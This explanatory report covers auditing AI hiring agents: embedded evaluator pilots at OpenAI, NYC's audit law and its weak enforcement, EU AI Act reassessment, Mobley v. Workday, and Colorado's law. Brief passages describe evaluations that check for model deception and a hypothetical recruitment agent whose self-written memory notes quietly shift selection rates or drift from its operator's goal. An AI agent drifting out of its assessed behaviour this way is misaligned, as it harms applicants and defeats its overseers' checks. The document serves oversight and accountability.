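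Other arrangements go further. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that a team of six from the evaluation company will spend four months inside OpenAI, examining training, tests and OpenAI's own use of its models. OpenAI has agreed to let the team publicly describe the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes these pilots but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

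Access that depends on a company's goodwill can influence what auditors write. Wijk and colleagues say they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A retailer that chooses and pays its auditor puts her under similar pressure. None of these access arrangements with developers covers discrimination, and no comparable arrangement gives an outsider access to the logs of an ordinary company that uses an agent to hire.

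### What a hiring log leaves out

An auditor can often find cheating in a single transcript, but usually can't find discrimination that way, because each rejection may look reasonable on its own. The disparity appears only when the auditor counts outcomes by group, so the log must record which group each person belongs to.

An agent's log usually includes an applicant's name and address, but not her ethnicity or whether she has a disability. Auditors sometimes estimate ethnicity from surnames and neighbourhoods, which introduces errors that tend to hide a disparity. For example, if an agent invites 60% of group A and 45% of group B, the impact ratio is 0.75. But if only 80% of the people the auditor assigns to each group belong to it, she will measure 57% for A and 48% for B. The measured ratio is then 0.84, so the agent appears to pass the four-fifths rule when it actually fails.

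It is better to ask applicants directly, make the answer voluntary, and keep it in a separate file that the agent can't open. The auditor can then match the file to the log. Some people won't answer, and those who do may differ from the rest, so the auditor should report how many answers are missing at each stage.

Rejected applicants also disappear from the records sooner than successful ones, who become employees with their own files. Over a year, the retailer might receive 1,000 applications from each group and invite applicants at the same rates of 60% and 45%. It keeps the records of everyone it invites but deletes rejected applications after six months. At the end of the year, 600 invited and 200 rejected applicants remain from group A, and 450 and 275 from group B. The invitation rates now appear to be 75% and 62%, a ratio of 0.83, so the agent passes again even though nobody has falsified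 anything.

The log contains even less about people the agent never considered. If the agent searches a database for candidates within five miles of a store, the log shows the search and the 200 names it returned, but not the people just beyond the limit. The auditor could repeat the search without the limit and compare the two lists, if the retailer saved a copy of the database from that day. She can also take real applications from the log, change only the name, and give both versions to a copy of the agent. This makes the paired-profile test more like the agent's real work, but it still includes only people who applied.

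## What legally required audits have shown

A retailer can refuse to let an outsider read its agent's log unless a law requires access. Audit laws also show how employers and regulators act when audits are compulsory, which experiments can't. The longest record comes from New York City.

### New York City's yearly audit

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which took effect on July 5, 2023, covers automated tools for hiring and promotion. *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DLA Piper, describes the law's scope and main duties.

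1. The employer decides whether its tool falls under the law. The tool must use machine learning, statistics or AI to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. City rules limit this to employers that rely on the output alone, weigh it more heavily than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a human conclusion.
2. The employer hires an independent auditor every year.
3. The auditor calculates selection or scoring rates by sex, race and ethnicity, and the impact ratios that follow from them.
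4. The employer posts a summary of the results on its website.
5. The employer tells candidates in the city that it uses the tool, what the tool assesses, and how to request an alternative.

The recruitment agent clearly falls under the law, because it rejects people with no human involved. If the retailer had a manager approve every rejection, it could argue that her judgement carried more weight than the ranking, even if she approved 99 in 100 without reading them.

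The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though it risks a lawsuit under other discrimination laws.

Some tools score people instead of selecting them. For these, the auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median, which can hide a disparity in who gets interviews. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, and 520 men and 480 women score above the median. The published ratio is 480/520, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 200, and 130 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 70/130, or 0.54.

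The auditor also has a lot of freedom in choosing the data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the law lets an audit leave out certain periods, as long as the employer discloses this. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 men and 1,000 women each quarter. It invites 70% of the men and 35% of the women in the first quarter, then 50% and 42% in each of the others. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.73 for the whole year, but 0.84 without the first quarter. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025), which draws on the authors' work at an audit firm, lists the reliability of data and the range of groups covered among the law's problems.

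The required audit does not cover age, disability, or people who never applied. If the provider replaces the model the day after the audit, the employer can keep using the old result for up to a year after the audit. The law does not address whether the tool still pursues the goal its operator set.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers for the documents that the law requires. They found audits for 18 employers (about 5%) and notices to candidates for 13 (about 3%).

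These figures don't show that 95% of the employers broke the law, because some had no such tool and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. An outsider who finds nothing on an employer's website can't tell these cases from a violation, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8, but they may not be representative, because employers with bad results have an obvious reason to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools, and 60 find ratios above 0.8 while 40 find ratios below it. If 18 of the 60 publish their results but only one of the 40 does, about 95% of the published audits will show ratios above 0.8.

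The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called the enforcement "ineffective", DLA Piper reports. The department had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same material. The department relied on complaints to find violations, but 75% of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's hotline never reached the department.

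Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 for a violation that lasts a year, but they deter only employers who expect to be caught. If the chance of being caught is 1 in 100, the expected fine for the year is $5,475, which could well be less than the price of an audit.

The department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including demonstrations of the tools and better handling of complaints. It is unclear whether compliance has improved in 2026. It is also unclear whether audits reduce discrimination, because employers didn't have to publish ratios before the law and few have done so since.

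### Self-assessment in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act is broader. It classes recruitment software as high-risk, including software that targets job advertisements, but the duties for such systems haven't started, so there is no record of compliance to examine yet. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed the duties for employment systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. For systems built into products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies.

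Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must check that it meets the EU AI Act's requirements, a process called a conformity assessment. For example, the provider must examine training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and test that the system performs consistently for its intended purpose. Under *Article 43*, providers of employment systems, such as hiring software, carry out this assessment themselves without an outside body, while providers of some biometric systems need one.

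Other duties continue after the sale. The system must log events automatically, and the provider must collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. The company using the system must also monitor it and report risks to the provider. Logs must be kept for at least six months, which is too short for a yearly audit because those from the first half of the year may already be gone.

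*Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) criticises these rules for not specifying how confident a provider must be that its system complies, how long that conclusion holds, and what share of certified systems may turn out to be unacceptable. A provider could meet the duty to monitor without collecting enough decisions to detect a growing gap between groups. The Commission still has to publish guidance on this monitoring, according to FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026).

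### When a saved note makes a new system

A provider must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". The Act defines this as a change that the provider didn't foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) explains that such a change legally creates a new system, even if the product keeps its name.

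Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, applies this definition to a retailer that buys software to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. The paper was part of a project that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. If the retailer starts using the software to judge existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance records and adds analysis of video recordings, the result is probably a substantial modification. Schnurr finds four other changes harder to classify:

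- The retailer uses the software for every job it advertises.
- It retrains the model on the past year's applications, which slightly shifts performance across demographic groups.
- It changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying model with a newer version that significantly changes the software's accuracy.

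How often a provider must reassess depends heavily on what it wrote in the first assessment. Schnurr points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of that assessment, and those that foresee more changes will have to reassess less often.

An agent that rewrites its own memory is even harder to classify, because nobody decides on each change. The Act exempts changes to systems that continue to learn after their sale only if the provider determined those changes in advance. *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed them. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) concludes that adaptation is not a substantial modification if the provider anticipated and evaluated it, but may be one if the provider neither foresaw nor tested it.

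Suppose the recruitment agent saves the note "prefer people who can start on Monday", and the note lowers the selection rate of applicants who must give notice. If the vendor had assessed the agent with such notes and set limits on their effect, the agent would still count as the system that passed the assessment. If the documents never mentioned memory, the note would be unforeseen, and the agent would need a new assessment if the note affected compliance.

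A vendor shouldn't be able to avoid the problem just by writing that the agent "may learn from experience", because it would have determined only that the agent can write notes, not what the notes may do. The vendor can't list every possible note in advance, but it can state which decisions notes may influence and how far selection rates may move before it must reassess the agent. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, so regulators may take a different view.

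Even a clear rule needs a fixed point of comparison, such as a frozen copy of the agent that passed the assessment. If an impact ratio starts at 0.98 and each new note lowers it by 1%, no single note looks important, but the ratio drops below 0.8 after 21 notes. *AI Agents Under EU Law* similarly argues that a provider who can't detect and describe an agent's drift can't tell whether the original assessment still covers the agent.

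A change to one system can also affect another. In another of Schnurr's examples, a provider makes a planned, routine update to a hospital's risk-scoring software. A separate program uses those scores to raise alarms on the ward, so it may start to perform worse even though nobody has changed it. Patients could then get worse care without either program legally counting as modified. The same problem could arise in recruitment if separate agents handle advertising, ranking and interviewing.

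### *Mobley v. Workday*

Without an audit, applicants may have to sue to find out how software treated them. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). In June 2026 a federal judge refused to dismiss discrimination claims against the company (Sellers, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, 2026).

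The case matters for audits because it concerns one vendor's software at many employers. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed applicants to join a collective claim of age discrimination, and more than 15,000 have joined. The plaintiffs also want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege discrimination by race, sex, age or disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises two filings of November 10, 2026, in which Workday opposes those classes and asks the court to break up the age collective. The hearing is on March 9, 2027, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated.

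Workday argues that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that no evidence shows its features scored most of the people who joined. The features compare résumés with job postings, measure how well an application matches a vacancy, and show past applicants to recruiters. Each employer chooses whether to turn them on and how to configure them. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled one of these features and nearly 500 that had not.

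That comparison is weak evidence that the features had no effect. People who join such a case have mostly been turned down, so they would report rejections by both kinds of employer even if the features made rejection more likely for older people. A better test would compare the gap in rejection rates between older and younger applicants at the same employer before and after it switched a feature on. But according to Bot Mutiny's summary, Workday says in its filings that the data handed over in the case don't include applicants' ages, so the plaintiffs' expert didn't analyse age. Workday also says the expert declined to give an opinion on causation.

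An audit law could have required employers to collect this information from the start. But New York's law wouldn't have helped with the age discrimination claim, because its audits don't cover age. The proposed classes also span six years of applications, and if nobody kept the earlier versions of the software, experts can't test how those versions ranked applicants.

### Colorado replaces assessments with notices

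Colorado passed a stricter law in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The original would have required companies to manage the risk of algorithmic discrimination and carry out impact assessments. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that businesses objected and that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement in April 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, in May 2026. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

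The new law requires neither a bias test nor an audit. An employer must tell applicants that it uses automated technology in a decision. If the result is unfavourable, the employer has 30 days to explain the decision and the technology's part in it. Applicants can then correct false data and ask for a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". An explanation may help someone whose record contains an error, but a woman who learns why an agent rejected her still can't tell whether it rejects women more often than men.

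Two other duties would help an auditor. Employers must keep records for at least three years, and developers must tell employers within a reasonable time about material updates, including changes to the model's parameters or default settings. Neither duty clearly covers notes that an agent writes for itself. The law describes a material update as something like a patch, a release or a new version, and a substantial modification as a deliberate change. It also excludes advertising and search from the decisions it regulates, so an agent could show a job advertisement to fewer women without triggering these duties.

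Discrimination remains illegal, and under the law developers and employers share liability according to their fault. A developer can't use a contract to shift the cost of its own discrimination to the retailer. But only the state's attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies will generally have 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general acts. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time job.

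The attorney general's detailed rules were still in draft at a public hearing on October 26, 2026. EPIC, a privacy group, and two other organisations asked for stronger rules. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply, and complained that the state had published no estimate of the cost.

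According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), California also has new rules that take effect on January 1, 2027, but they cover only systems that make significant decisions without human involvement. Businesses must generally let people opt out of such a system or appeal to a human. Some hiring tools are exempt if they work for their purpose without unlawful discrimination, which gives employers a reason to test them.

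### What the rules require

| Rule | Check for disparity | Check for kept goals | Check for change after launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | Yes, every year, by sex, race and ethnicity | No | Only at the next yearly audit |
| EU AI Act, for hiring from December 2027 | Partly: the provider examines its data for bias, with no required ratio | Partly: the provider tests the system against its intended purpose | Yes: logs, monitoring, and reassessment after a substantial modification |
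| Colorado, from January 2027 | No | No | No, but developers must announce material updates |
| US discrimination law, as in *Mobley v. Workday* | No, but employers can be liable for a disparity | No | No |

The EU's entry for goals is only partial because a system's intended purpose is the use its provider states, such as ranking applicants. The goal the retailer assigns, such as keeping turnover low, is narrower and might change every month. An agent could stop pursuing that goal and still rank applicants competently.

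### For and against compulsory independent audits

New York's record supports the argument that compulsory audits can give false assurance. An applicant who finds a ratio of 0.92 on a website may conclude that the employer's agent treats women fairly. But the figure could be eleven months old and describe a model the provider has since withdrawn. It could also be based on who scored above the median, when only the top tenth get interviews. Without an audit, she would at least know that she had no information. Much of this problem would disappear if the summary had to name the exact version tested and the audit expired when that version changed.

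Cost is a more serious objection for small employers. If an audit costs $30,000, a retailer that hires 5,000 people pays $6 per hire, while a shop that hires ten pays $3,000. Employers could share one audit of the vendor's software, but pooled figures can hide a bad configuration. Suppose ten employers of equal size use the same tool. Nine invite 50% of men and 48% of women, and the tenth invites 50% of men and 25% of women. The pooled ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.91, but the tenth employer's ratio is 0.5. A sensible compromise would be to audit the vendor's product fully and run a cheaper check of selection rates at each employer.

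There may also be too few qualified auditors. Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs expertise to match every role in the development team, because it can't audit work that none of its members understand. If a law increases demand for audits faster than people can learn to do them, many of the audits will be poor.

Auditors who count as independent under the law can still depend on their clients, and an employer can choose one who is likely to give a good result. Some of the best evidence that this is a problem comes from pollution audits. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, reports an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had chosen and paid their own auditors. Those auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group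 of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution. Chimney emissions are easier to measure than discrimination, but employers have the same incentive to pick a lenient auditor.

The main argument for compulsory audits is that the alternatives give applicants very little information. A rejected applicant sees only her own rejection, and the company that holds the rest of the data has good reason to keep it private. Self-assessment doesn't solve this, because the provider chooses the tests and benefits from passing them. A lawsuit can force a company to hand over its data, but *Mobley* has taken more than three years, and Workday says the data still lack applicants' ages.

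Diakopoulos argues that audits don't guarantee accountability, because they only produce information that others must understand and use. New York's enforcement department had 32 published audits to examine and found one problem. New York's failures are therefore a stronger argument against letting employers decide whether they need an audit and who performs it than against independent audits. A law could require every large employer to declare whether it uses such a tool, and have the regulator assign the auditor.

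Article 43 of the AI Act allows the European Commission, without a new act of parliament, to bring outside bodies into the assessment of employment systems after it considers how well self-assessment works and whether those bodies have enough capacity. Changing the assessor might not be enough, since Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, in *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, question whether several of the Act's procedures are suitable for assessing AI.
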